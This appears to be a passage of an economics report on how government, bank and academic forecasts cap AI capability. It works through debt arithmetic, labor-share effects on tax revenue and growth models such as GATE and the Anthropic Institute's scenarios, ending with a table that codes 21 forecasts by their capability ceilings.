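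The OECD has outlined four scenarios for AI through 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and considers them all plausible. In the fastest scenario, AI broadly matches or surpasses human abilities. The OECD's growth forecasts do not appear to include that scenario, and their highest case is "expanded AI capabilities". One part of an organization can therefore consider human-level AI by 2030 plausible while another leaves it out of its productivity forecasts.

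Economists who study the budget tend instead to start from an economic outcome and leave open what AI can do. Dynan, Elmendorf (CBO's director from 2009 to 2015) and Sheiner added four AI scenarios to CBO's thirty-year baseline.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 points | none | everyone, in proportion to income |
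| 2 | 0.5 points | none | the top fifth |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2% | the top fifth |
| 4 | 1 point | 6% | owners of capital in the top fifth |

The top scenario, the fourth, is limited to one extra point of TFP growth a year and a 6% fall in the number of workers. Karger and colleagues estimate that the information technology boom of the late 1990s contributed about 0.65 points a year, so this scenario amounts to a boom about 50% larger that lasts for thirty years. That is a big change, but far short of an economy in which machines can replace most workers.

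Dynan and colleagues say that their scenarios are illustrations covering only some of the possibilities, and that assigning probabilities would be exceedingly difficult. They describe three possibilities they left out: AI has little effect, AI helps lower earners most, or people use their higher pay to work less. All three are gentler than the fourth scenario, and neither the scenarios nor the listed omissions cover what happens to the federal budget if AI does more than in that scenario.

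*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, Brookings, 2026) bases its largest case on historical evidence and calls it a "once-in-a-generation productivity shock". This limits the largest case to the best that earlier technologies achieved. The choice is defensible because only past booms have data, but it assumes from the start that AI will not exceed them.

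### What faster growth does to the debt

Capability assumptions reach the budget mostly through growth. A government's debt matters in relation to GDP, and that ratio changes from year to year as follows:

debt ratio next year = debt ratio × (1 + r) ÷ (1 + g) + p

Here r is the average interest rate on the debt, g is the growth rate of GDP in current dollars, and p is the primary deficit (the deficit excluding interest payments) as a percentage of GDP. Faster growth lowers the ratio of debt to GDP because it raises GDP without adding to the existing debt.

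A simplified model of the US budget uses numbers from CBO's projections. Debt starts at 101% of GDP in 2026. Interest costs are about 3.2% of the debt in 2026 and 3.8% in 2036, so the model uses 3.5% for the interest rate, r. GDP growth in current dollars averages about 3.9%. In CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), revenue averages roughly 17.7% of GDP and spending other than interest roughly 20%, which leaves a primary deficit of 2.3%. After ten years the formula gives debt of 120% of GDP, the same as CBO's own projection for 2036.

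The next step raises growth by half a point or two points a year and holds the interest rate fixed. Because the result depends on government spending, the table shows one version in which spending keeps pace with the larger economy and another in which it stays at the dollar amount it would have been without the faster growth. The last column adds a fall in labor's share of income to the first version.

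| Growth | Debt after ten years, spending keeps pace with GDP | Debt if spending stays at the planned dollars | Debt if spending keeps pace and labor's share falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As CBO projects | 120% | 120% | 127% |
| Half a point higher | 115% | 110% | 122% |
| Two points higher | 101% | 83% | 108% |

Half a point of extra annual growth slows the rise in debt as a share of GDP but does not stop it. With two extra points and spending that keeps pace, the ratio ends the decade where it began. It falls, to 83%, only if the government also holds spending to the old dollar amounts. Two extra points would mean average growth of 5.9% a year in current dollars through 2036, above the range of 2.7% to 5.1% to which CBO gives a two-thirds chance.

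Assumptions about spending deserve as much attention as assumptions about AI. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 percentage points of TFP growth would lower federal debt after thirty years by 39 percentage points of GDP, from a baseline of 175%. Of those 39 points, 30 come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP. One reason is that Social Security, the public pension program, ties a new retiree's first benefit to wages but later increases only to prices, so retirees' benefits fall behind when wages grow quickly.

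Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this happen. Defense spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and other spending outside the big benefit programs has shown none for six. If Congress continues this pattern, the first column is the better guide, and much of the projected gain is an artifact of CBO's projection method.

Higher interest rates could offset more of the improvement. CBO expects rates to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does. If the rate on all federal debt rose by the same half point as growth, the improvement from 120% to 115% would disappear. The loss over ten years would be smaller, because the government pays the new rate only on new borrowing and on old debt as it comes due. AI might not raise rates at all. In *Transformative AI*, a Bank of England keynote giving his own views, Korinek (2026) described two opposing forces. A rush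 to invest in AI pushes rates up, while workers who fear for their jobs save more, which pushes rates down.

### Why a falling labor share costs revenue

The last column of the table rests on a difference in tax rates. The US government taxes wages more heavily than profits, dividends and capital gains. Suppose that workers receive 60% of GDP and pay 23% of it in federal tax, while owners of capital receive 40% and pay 10%. These rates are illustrative, but they give a realistic total:

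(0.60 × 0.23) + (0.40 × 0.10) = 0.178, or 17.8% of GDP

If AI then shifts ten percentage points of GDP from workers to owners, revenue becomes:

(0.50 × 0.23) + (0.50 × 0.10) = 0.165, or 16.5% of GDP

The treasury loses 1.3% of GDP a year by the end of the decade. If the shift happens evenly over that time, it adds about seven percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP. With half a point of extra growth, debt then ends at 122% of GDP, slightly higher than with no AI boom. With two points, it ends at 108%, still well below the baseline.

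A ten-point fall within ten years would be drastic, but in the two-point case it only means that workers as a group earn about what they would have without the boom, and that owners of capital receive all the extra income. Dynan and colleagues assume the same division in their fourth scenario.

The Budget Lab at Yale has modeled these effects in more detail. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that in the lab's most optimistic scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, debt levels off as a share of the economy. In the scenario that Fortune (2026) describes, labor productivity grows by 2.5% a year, and the government could fully reverse the rise in debt only if it refused to support workers displaced by AI. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports a later analysis that adds the shift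 from wages to lower-taxed capital income and finds a smaller improvement than one might expect. On that shift, Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?* cites a Budget Lab estimate that the revenue boost could be roughly half as large by 2030.

Harris and colleagues find that their large productivity shock would cut the yearly deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but that five side effects could offset more than half of that gain. Three are the shift toward capital income, higher interest rates and the cost of supporting people who stop working. The other two are specific to AI. Medical advances could lengthen lives and so raise pension and health spending, and an AI arms race could raise defense spending.

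News coverage of this estimate confuses totals with yearly rates, a problem that also affects productivity forecasts. The headline of Bove (2026), *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, suggests a one-off cut in the debt. But Harris and colleagues' summary gives a cut in the *deficit* of about 5% of GDP by 2036, or about $2.3 trillion at CBO's projected GDP for that year. The $2.2 trillion therefore looks like one year's saving.

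Assuming more capable AI pushes the debt forecast in both directions. The economy should grow faster, but replacing more workers should also shrink the income that governments tax most. A baseline with weak AI probably understates growth and overstates how safe the tax base is. In the example, the growth effect is much larger than the tax effect at two points and slightly smaller at half a point, so the worst case for a treasury is AI that can replace workers but doesn't speed up the economy much.

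### A plan in tiers and a plan on one path

A government can avoid betting on one forecast by deciding in advance what it would do in several. The AI company Anthropic proposed a plan of this kind for the United States in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger and sorts policies into three tiers:

- At about 5% unemployment, the government would give people investment accounts, insure the wages of those who have to take lower-paid jobs, and fund training.
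- At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically and pay for basic needs once the insurance runs out.
- Above all historical peaks, it would replace lost income for a large part of the workforce and find new taxes to pay for it, possibly on capital gains, consumption or the use of AI.

Anthropic designed its recommendations for the wide use of AI that firms can already buy or that it expects within about a year, so they have an explicit, near-term ceiling on AI capability. The third tier tries to address what lies beyond that ceiling and is vaguer as a result. The company says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that situation and instead lists candidates for research. It also has an interest in the subject, since its products could cause the disruption and it would pay some of the taxes.

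Tiers are attractive because people don't have to agree on how capable AI will become. Skeptics can accept the third tier because they expect never to use it. But some policies have to start before any trigger is met. Anthropic puts the investment accounts in the first tier because they need years to grow, so the government would have to pay for them before it knew whether they were necessary. Other measures could do harm if conditions worsened. Tax credits for firms that keep their staff may help in a temporary slump, but in a lasting one they would tie people's incomes more closely to jobs that are disappearing.

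Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* points out a weakness in using unemployment as the trigger. People who give up looking for work, or who never find a first job, do not count as unemployed. In Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario, AI raises unemployment by two percentage points and lowers labor force participation by four. Adding those two points to CBO's normal rate of 4.2% gives unemployment of 6.2%, far below the 10% trigger for Anthropic's second tier, even though 6% of workers are no longer working. Anthropic also advises governments to watch participation, wages and labor's share of income, but does not say what level of any of these should trigger a response.

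The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues also recommends triggers for reassessing planning assumptions, including some based on AI itself. For example, planners would reassess when AI can complete software projects of several weeks without help, or when it does more than half of AI research. Such signs should appear before any rise in unemployment. For workforce policy, however, Sarma and colleagues think that governments can wait for effects in the labor market. One argument for waiting is that benefits triggered by a new capability would start too early if firms adopted it slowly. Anthropic notes that many US states took months to set up emergency unemployment benefits during the pandemic, so governments may do better to use early signals to prepare payment systems.

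The law sets Social Security's payroll tax and benefit formula, and both stay the same whatever happens with AI. Congress will have to revisit them soon, because CBO expects the retirement trust fund to run out of reserves in 2032. That date is too close for assumptions about AI to change it much, but those assumptions matter more for whatever changes Congress makes, since new tax rates and benefits would probably apply for decades.

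The official projections for those decades follow a single path, in which wages remain a stable source of revenue. CBO projects payroll taxes of 5.7% of GDP in both 2026 and 2036. If labor's share fell from 60% to 50%, as in the example, and payroll taxes fell in proportion, to about 4.8% of GDP, Social Security and Medicare, the health program for older people, would lose nearly 1% of GDP a year. Even without that loss, the gap between the two programs' spending and their payroll taxes and premiums grows from 2.7% of GDP in 2026 to an average of 5.2% in 2047–2056, according to AEI's summary of CBO's figures.

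Faster growth would narrow that gap, but mostly by letting existing pensions fall behind wages. *AI's displacement of workers necessitates 'ambitious fiscal innovation', says US think tank* (Global Government Forum, 2026) describes a report in which Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood warn that AI threatens traditional tax bases by reducing demand for human labor. Common proposals include taxes on robots, computing power and AI-generated text. A tiered version of Social Security could introduce such a tax only if labor's share of income fell below a set level. Congress could include that rule in the law that repairs the trust fund, without deciding which AI forecast is right.

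## Models in which AI capability can rise

Official forecasters mostly assume a small, fixed effect from AI in their baselines. Some economists instead let AI's abilities change from year to year, so they can estimate what happens to output, wages and jobs if AI learns to do half of all office work, or all work. Their results for yearly growth range from about 2% to 30%, and much of the spread comes from assumptions that have little to do with AI.

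### An index that climbs through the tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break jobs into much smaller tasks than O*NET does. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. They rank these tasks by complexity, which is the amount of computing a machine needs to do each one. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet needs almost none, while walking over uneven ground needs a great deal, even though people find it easy.

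An *automation index* marks the most complex task that machines can do at a given time. It rises at a constant percentage rate, as computing power has. Firms use either people or machines, whichever is cheaper, for tasks below the index and need people for tasks above it.

The outcome depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, the index eventually passes it and machines can do everything. Otherwise, people will always have some work that machines can't do, even if the index rises forever. Korinek and Suh justify a maximum by noting that the human brain has finite computing capacity. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), in which Korinek summarizes the model, describes four scenarios that differ mainly in how complex human tasks are. AI improves steadily in all of them.

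| Scenario | Work that only people can do | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | shrinks by 1% a year but never runs out | rise along with output |
| Bout of automation | shrinks suddenly, but some very complex tasks remain | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |
| Baseline AGI | none after 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | none after 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |

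Output grows by about 2% a year in the business-as-usual scenario and eventually by 18% a year in the two AGI scenarios. So a forecaster can assume that AI improves forever and still predict ordinary growth, as long as human work contains an endless supply of harder tasks. The dates in the AGI scenarios are inputs to the model. Korinek and Suh took them from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

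### Why wages collapse, and where the 18% comes from

In this model, wages collapse before machines can do everything. At the start, machines can do 61% of tasks, and the economy has 4.6 units of capital for each worker. One unit of capital does as much as one worker on any task that machines can do, so there is enough capital for 4.6 ÷ 5.6, or 82%, of all work. If the share of tasks that machines can do rises above 82% before firms have built more machines, some people have to do work that a machine could do. No worker can then earn more than it costs to rent a machine that does the same job.

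With the paper's inputs, the wage falls from about 1.40 units of output to 0.50, a drop of 64%. Cunningham lists a fall of about 85%, which is hard to reconcile with those inputs. Investment can delay the wage collapse because more capital raises the 82% threshold. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

The growth rate after full automation follows from a short formula:

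growth = (share of output saved × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

0.56 × 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.18

After full automation, growth no longer depends on AI's abilities, because AI can already do everything. It depends on households saving 56% of output. If they saved only about 22%, which is enough to keep the capital stock from shrinking at the start of the simulation, growth would be less than 1% a year. Households save more after full automation because capital is a much better investment. Each new machine then adds as much output as the last, whereas before full automation extra machines add less and less because too few people are available to do the remaining tasks.

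Korinek and Suh also show that other assumptions can overturn these results. If a fixed supply of minerals accounts for 10% of production, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and growth eventually stops. But if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages could keep rising even when machines can do all work.

### GATE, where investment buys capability

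Korinek and Suh choose how fast AI improves. In *GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, the pace depends on how much the world invests in AI:

1. Investors spend part of world output on chips, data centers and research into better algorithms.
2. The spending raises *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better software. Four times as many chips running software that needs half as much computing give eight times the effective compute.
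3. Developers use some of this compute to train AI, and more training compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks. They use the rest to run "digital workers" on those tasks.
4. Digital workers, people and capital together produce output, and part of it goes back into step 1.

An imaginary planner makes all investment decisions to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. By default, the planner knows how AI will develop.

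According to Cunningham's summary, world output is growing by 30% a year by 2035 under the default settings, compared with about 3% in recent history. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks.

Growth of 20% a year can come from a single large rise in the level of output, and it would end unless AI learned to do more tasks. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from the tasks it can. If AI did 30% of tasks in unlimited amounts and all workers moved to the other 70%, the economy's effective labor could rise to at most 0.70^(−2.54), or about 2.5 times its old level. Over five years, that increase is 20% a year. If displaced workers could not move to other tasks, the limit would be about 1.7 times the old level.

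Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the model's growth predictions by adding three frictions: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI will ever automate, and workers who cannot change tasks. Predicted growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

The people who built GATE do not treat the model's default numbers as a forecast. Potlogea and Ho call its default growth rate for 2027, 23%, extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the planned cost of OpenAI's Stargate data-center project, and they cannot fully explain the gap. Cunningham quotes Erdil, who started the GATE project according to Epoch AI's documentation, as not personally predicting that US growth will average 30% over the next ten years,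 because of longer timelines and uncertainty about the model. Growth at that average rate would make the US economy almost 14 times as large in a decade, which is a stronger claim than growth reaching 30% by 2035. On a later Epoch AI podcast, the speakers projected growth of 10% a year by 2035, and joked that economists would call this insanely high and AI people would call it insanely low.

Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative description of how AI and the economy might interact. In a review for Epoch AI, Ben Golub found some of the cost assumptions controversial but valued the model as "a starting point to argue about". That seems the right way to use it. The 30% figure shows that a fairly standard growth model can produce explosive growth once AI can do most work. It is poor evidence about when that will happen, because the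 planner's first investment decision in the model is already far from what investors did.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers a much shorter period, from 2026 to the start of 2030. It is a working paper written for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic. Much like the productivity formula, its model uses exposure, adoption and the saving per task. It also includes the share of AI use that replaces a worker and the number of new human tasks that appear for each automated one.

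All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affects 14% of tasks and performs or assists with 10% of the work on them. The table shows the inputs the economists chose for the start of 2030, followed by the results.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Work on those tasks done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
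| Fall in cost where AI is used | – | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI use that replaces a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the latest year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast because its first three inputs are almost the same. This paper's low scenario thus reaches roughly Acemoglu's ten-year upper bound within six years of the 2024 starting point.

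Capability and adoption are separate inputs in the first-order formula, and capability has the larger effect over the range these economists consider. The modest scenario's inputs give a TFP gain of 0.7%. Raising only capability to its level in the extreme scenario increases the gain to 4.8%, raising only adoption increases it to 2.2%, and raising both increases it to about 14%. The two inputs are not independent, though, since people presumably use AI more when it works better.

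The unemployment figures depend heavily on an assumption about wages. Korinek and colleagues assume that the pay of cognitive workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) moves halfway each year toward the level at which all of them could find work. If pay adjusted at once, unemployment in the extreme scenario would be only 3.1%, but cognitive workers' wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, unemployment would be 15.2%. AI capability is the same in all these cases, so you can't infer it from unemployment alone.

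In the extreme scenario, total labor income is only 0.5% higher than it would be without AI, which may be the most important result for public budgets. Owners of capital receive nearly all of the 32% gain in GDP. The economists calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would require transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

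Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about AI's future abilities and use, and used the answers as inputs to the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. The survey is useful for checking what the public expects, but the respondents have no special knowledge of AI, and about 30% expected AI to save no time even on tasks suited to it.

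### How a 13% productivity gain goes with 15% growth

Growth of 15.4% a year seems far too high for the extreme scenario's productivity gain. The paper measures the gain on each task in logarithms, in which a 55% fall in cost is 0.80. With labor's share of income at 60%, the first-order formula gives:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144

That is a total TFP gain of about 14% since 2024, compared with 13.4% in the full model, which allows for weak links. Spread evenly over six years, the gain would be only about 2% a year.

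The gain is very uneven over the six years because the last three inputs rise together and the formula multiplies them. On the paper's curves, those inputs are about 0.41, 0.42 and 0.70 at the start of 2029, which gives a gain of 7%. A year later the gain is 14%, so about half of it comes in the last year. TFP grows by 7.3% in that year, including the 1% that the economists assume would have happened without AI.

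Most of the remaining growth comes from additional capital, which TFP leaves out by definition. When AI replaces workers, firms need more computers and data centers, and by 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Capital receives about 47% of income on average over the period, so the extra capital raises output by about 24%. Higher unemployment lowers it by between 4% and 5%. A rough check on GDP is therefore:

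1.134 × 1.24 × 0.955 ≈ 1.34

This is close to the paper's 1.32. The yearly growth rate likewise combines a burst of TFP growth, rapid investment and normal labor force growth.

The result depends on whether investors can supply that much capital. In the main version, the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in what its owners can charge for it. If it grew by only 1%, AI would raise GDP by 21% instead of 32%, and would lower the average wage by 9% instead of raising it by 10%.

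Growth of 15% also would not last. If the paper's curves continued past 2030, AI's contribution to TFP growth would peak at about 7 percentage points during 2030 and fall to about 3 points in 2034, because by then AI would be doing nearly all the work the model allows it to do. The scenario ends when growth is near its peak, so its final annual figure is a poor basis for forecasting the 2030s.

### The ceilings that remain

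Korinek and colleagues limit AI to cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4% of US workers. In their model, AI has no direct effect on the work of builders, cleaners or care assistants. They say this limit is the main reason their scenarios stop at 2030. Excluding manual work is reasonable over such a short period, since robots probably can't take over most of it in less than four years. But scenarios extended to 2040 should include it.

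The exclusion also affects the results before 2030. In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive work are 34% higher than they would be without AI, because demand for manual work rises and no machine can do it. The difference would be smaller if robots improved at the same time, which matters to readers who might take it as a reason to retrain as an electrician.

The paper's most extreme scenario also limits how much AI saves, with costs falling by 55% where people use AI in 2030. The paper cites an earlier estimate, based on conversations with the chatbot Claude, that corresponds to a saving of about 80%. The economists sensibly prefer to start from the lower numbers from field trials and leading firms, but even their most extreme scenario assumes a smaller saving than the Claude-based estimate.

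Even in the extreme scenario, automated research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. The economists consider this effect a likely lower bound because the model has no feedback from research to AI's own abilities. They include any such self-improvement through the inputs they choose. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public version of the study, reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress. Others regarded the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment.

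GATE also leaves out robots, but with the opposite effect. Epoch AI assumes that software alone can replace people in every task, including physical ones such as laying bricks, and that any task becomes automatable with enough computing power and innovation. Because physical work in GATE needs no robots, its growth estimate is too high or too early. In the Anthropic Institute's model, machines never do physical work, which makes the growth estimate too low if robots improve.

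### If every task can be automated

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of valuable work at some finite cost, and that computing power will grow without limit. The paper does not try to show that AGI is coming or when. Its forecast about the distant future is conditional on these assumptions and sets no ceiling on AI capability.

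The argument depends on the difference between *bottleneck* and *supplementary* work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Otherwise, its price rises without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics and science as examples. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality or academic economics, can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows.

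Suppose people keep one bottleneck task, such as running power plants, while computers do everything else. As computing power grows, the economy produces more of everything except electricity, until extra electricity is worth more than anything else computers could produce. Using computers to run power plants then becomes worthwhile too. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so computers eventually do at least part of each bottleneck task, and output then grows at the same rate as computing power.

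People can still work and earn money. If replicating an accountant's work would take $40,000 of computing a year, an employer will pay the accountant up to $40,000 a year. That limit does not rise as the economy grows, so labor's share of income falls toward zero.

Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI, while Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse. One likely reason is that the models start from different economies. Korinek and Suh begin with an economy full of machines, where workers earn well because they are scarce and do tasks that machines can't. Restrepo's model has no capital apart from computing resources, so workers have less of this advantage to lose.

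Some work may never be automated, because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports this as a prediction that AI won't automate most human work. Restrepo formally shows only that some supplementary work *may* be left to people, and calls the larger claim an "intriguing possibility".

How far away this world is depends on the amount of computing power. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, computing power would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million. It grew a thousandfold from 1980 to 2007.

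At that pace, the required growth would take roughly 45 to 60 years, though AI investment is now growing much faster and better algorithms would reduce the computing each task needs.

Both of Restrepo's premises have drawn replies. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical bottlenecks to the model. If computers can never do one essential physical task at any cost, people keep doing it however much computing power grows. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people who can check AI's work will be the scarce resource, and that an economy full of unchecked AI work could look productive while producing little of value. Both replies describe a task that people must go on doing, which the premise of AGI rules out, and neither identifies a mistake in Restrepo's reasoning.

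### When AI does all the thinking

A Brookings paper by Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), falls between these models. It divides the economy into intelligence work, which AI can take over completely, and physical work, where the number of machines and people grows much more slowly. Each kind of work depends on the other. For example, a better building plan has some value, but people or machines still have to pour the concrete.

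Suppose that each kind of work starts at 1 and counts equally, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Then:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ intelligence + 0.5 ÷ physical work)

A tenfold increase in intelligence raises output from 1 to 1.82, a hundredfold increase raises it to 1.98, and no increase can raise it above 2. The "saturation" in the title refers to this limit. With an elasticity of 1, a hundredfold increase would raise output tenfold, and output would have no upper limit.

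Workers who lose intelligence jobs can move to physical ones, which raises the limit on output. If they increased physical work by half, output could reach 3. The richer economy pushes wages up, but competition for physical jobs pushes them down. In the paper's main simulation, wages first rise and then fall as AI takes over more intelligence work.

This model puts no ceiling on AI's ability to think, but in the example AI alone can at most double output. If physical work grows slowly because robots are too clumsy to pour concrete, the limit is one of capability, and better AI would raise it. If robots can pour concrete but factories need decades to build enough of them, the limit is economic and would remain for those decades even with perfect AI.

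## A count of ceilings across the major forecasts

Of the 21 forecasts in the table below, 13 contain a capability ceiling, five contain none, and three have too little published information about their assumptions to tell. The table covers most of the forecasts described so far that appeared after the release of ChatGPT. It is a selection of prominent work, so the shares don't describe economic forecasting in general.

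The table includes only forecasts that attach an economic outcome to a date or period. This leaves out the ILO's and the IMF's global exposure estimates, which describe existing jobs, and theoretical papers such as Restrepo's. The table also omits growth outlooks that give a single rate and nothing about AI, such as those of Federal Reserve policymakers. When a team has updated the same method several times, the table lists only the first version, so an institution that publishes often does not count more than once.

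### Coding rules

The coding uses the same test and the same five kinds of ceiling as before, with these additions:

- A ceiling counts even if the forecaster lets AI improve, as long as the limit is far below what very capable AI could reach.
- Where a forecast has several ceilings, the first one listed seems to do most to hold the result down.
- A set of scenarios has a top-scenario limit only if even its most capable AI could not do most human work.
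- "Stated" means that the authors say in the main text that better AI would change the result. The label applies to the first ceiling listed.

Santander's *The macroeconomic effects of artificial intelligence*, which is not in the table, gives a good example of a stated ceiling. It calls human-level AI speculative and says that the next decade "will be shaped by today's more modest technologies", so readers who disagree can see which part of the argument to change.

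| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Headline result | Kind of ceiling | Stated or hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Governments* | | | | | |
| UK Government Office for Science | 2023 | 2030 | Growth starts to pick up in the most advanced scenario | None | – |
| CBO, ten-year baseline | 2026 | 2036 | AI adds 0.1 points a year to TFP growth | Fixed snapshot | Hidden |
| CBO, thirty-year projection | 2026 | 2056 | GDP grows 1.3% a year in the late 2040s | Unclear | – |
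| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2026 | 2035 | Employment rises 3.5% | Unclear | – |
| *International bodies* | | | | | |
| BIS | 2024 | 10 years | GDP almost 30% higher | One-time gain, excluded domain | Hidden |
| OECD | 2024 | 10 years | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year of US TFP growth | Fixed snapshot, excluded domain, top-scenario limit | Hidden |
| IMF economists, Europe | 2025 | 5 years | Productivity about 1% higher in total | Fixed snapshot, excluded domain | Stated |
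| World Economic Forum, employer survey | 2025 | 2030 | Net gain of 78 million jobs | Unclear | – |
| World Economic Forum, scenarios | 2026 | 2030 | Four possible job markets | Top-scenario limit | Hidden |
| *Banks and consulting firms* | | | | | |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | 10 years from wide adoption | 1.5 points a year of labor productivity growth | Fixed snapshot, excluded domain | Stated |
| McKinsey | 2023 | 2060 | Half of work activities automated by about 2045 | None | – |
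| *Academics and policy researchers* | | | | | |
| Baily and colleagues | 2023 | 20 years | Output 18% higher, plus 1 point of growth a year | Fixed snapshot, excluded domain | Stated |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 10 years | TFP at most 0.66% higher in total | Fixed snapshot, excluded domain | Hidden |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | 10 years | 0.68 points a year of TFP growth | Fixed snapshot, excluded domain | Hidden |
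| Korinek and Suh | 2024 | 5 to 20 years until AGI | Growth of up to 18% a year | None | – |
| Arnon | 2025 | 2075 | GDP 3.7% higher | One-time gain, fixed snapshot, excluded domain | Stated |
| Dynan and colleagues | 2026 | 30 years | 0.5 to 1 points a year of TFP growth | Top-scenario limit | Stated |
| Harris and colleagues | 2026 | 2036 | Deficit falls from 6% to 2% of GDP, before side effects | Top-scenario limit | Hidden |
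| Karger and colleagues, expert survey | 2026 | 2030 and 2050 | GDP growth of 2.5% a year | None | – |
| *AI companies and AI research groups* | | | | | |
| Epoch AI, GATE | 2025 | 2035 | World output growing 30% a year | None | – |
| Anthropic Institute | 2026 | Start of 2030 | GDP 1.6% to 32.4% higher | Excluded domain, top-scenario limit | Stated |

### Three hard cases

The OECD economists' work is the hardest to classify because one of their inputs is forward-looking and another is not. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), which uses a recent version of their method, describes its "expanded capabilities" measure of exposure as more forward-looking. Like the E2 label, this measure covers new software but only the language models of 2023. Switching to it raises the exposed share of tasks by about half, from 20–40%, depending on the country, to just over 30–60%.

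The gain on each task stays at 30%. Filippucci and colleagues mention newer studies of legal work that found gains of 34% to 140%, but they rely on the three most precise estimates. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Supplemental Appendix* to a related paper lists seven experiments run between 2020 and 2023. The average gain was 37%, or 31% without the programming studies.

The 30% figure is conservative partly for reasons unrelated to AI's future abilities. Some of the seven experiments measured time saved, while others measured extra output. A worker who needs 40% less time for each task can do 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as many, a gain of 67%. Converted to extra output, the seven results average 57%. Using that figure would nearly double the OECD's productivity gain without assuming any AI progress since 2023. The economists keep the lower figure partly because gains in an experiment may not carry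 over to ordinary workplaces.

*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) forecasts up to 0.9 percentage points a year of US TFP growth. A footnote in the appendix says that gains can rise as AI models become more powerful. The ceiling would count as stated if that note were in the main text.

The OECD team has raised its ceilings before, but only one at a time. In slides from 2025, one extra scenario raises the gain to 100% in the three most exposed industries, and another extends exposure to physical tasks. *AI Meets Trade* leaves out robots because its authors are unsure whether advances in generative AI will lead to breakthroughs in robotics.

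Arnon's forecast is hard to classify for a different reason. Its labor cost savings rise over time, which partly relaxes the assumption that AI capability stays fixed. The table still lists it because the exposure labels date from 2023 and the savings stop rising at 40%. Reviewers can easily overlook such a limit. International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) calls the forecast a middle-ground estimate and says the results depend on the speed of adoption and on whether lower costs lead to more output. It reports the rise to 40% but does not list that limit among these factors.

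It is unclear whether Acemoglu's one sentence about the "current suite" of AI advances counts as stating the ceiling. Acemoglu does not say there that better AI would raise the gain, so the table lists the ceiling as hidden. By these rules, the main ceiling is stated in six forecasts and hidden in seven. Counting Acemoglu's sentence and the OECD footnote as statements would change this to eight stated and five hidden, so the split is the least certain of the totals.

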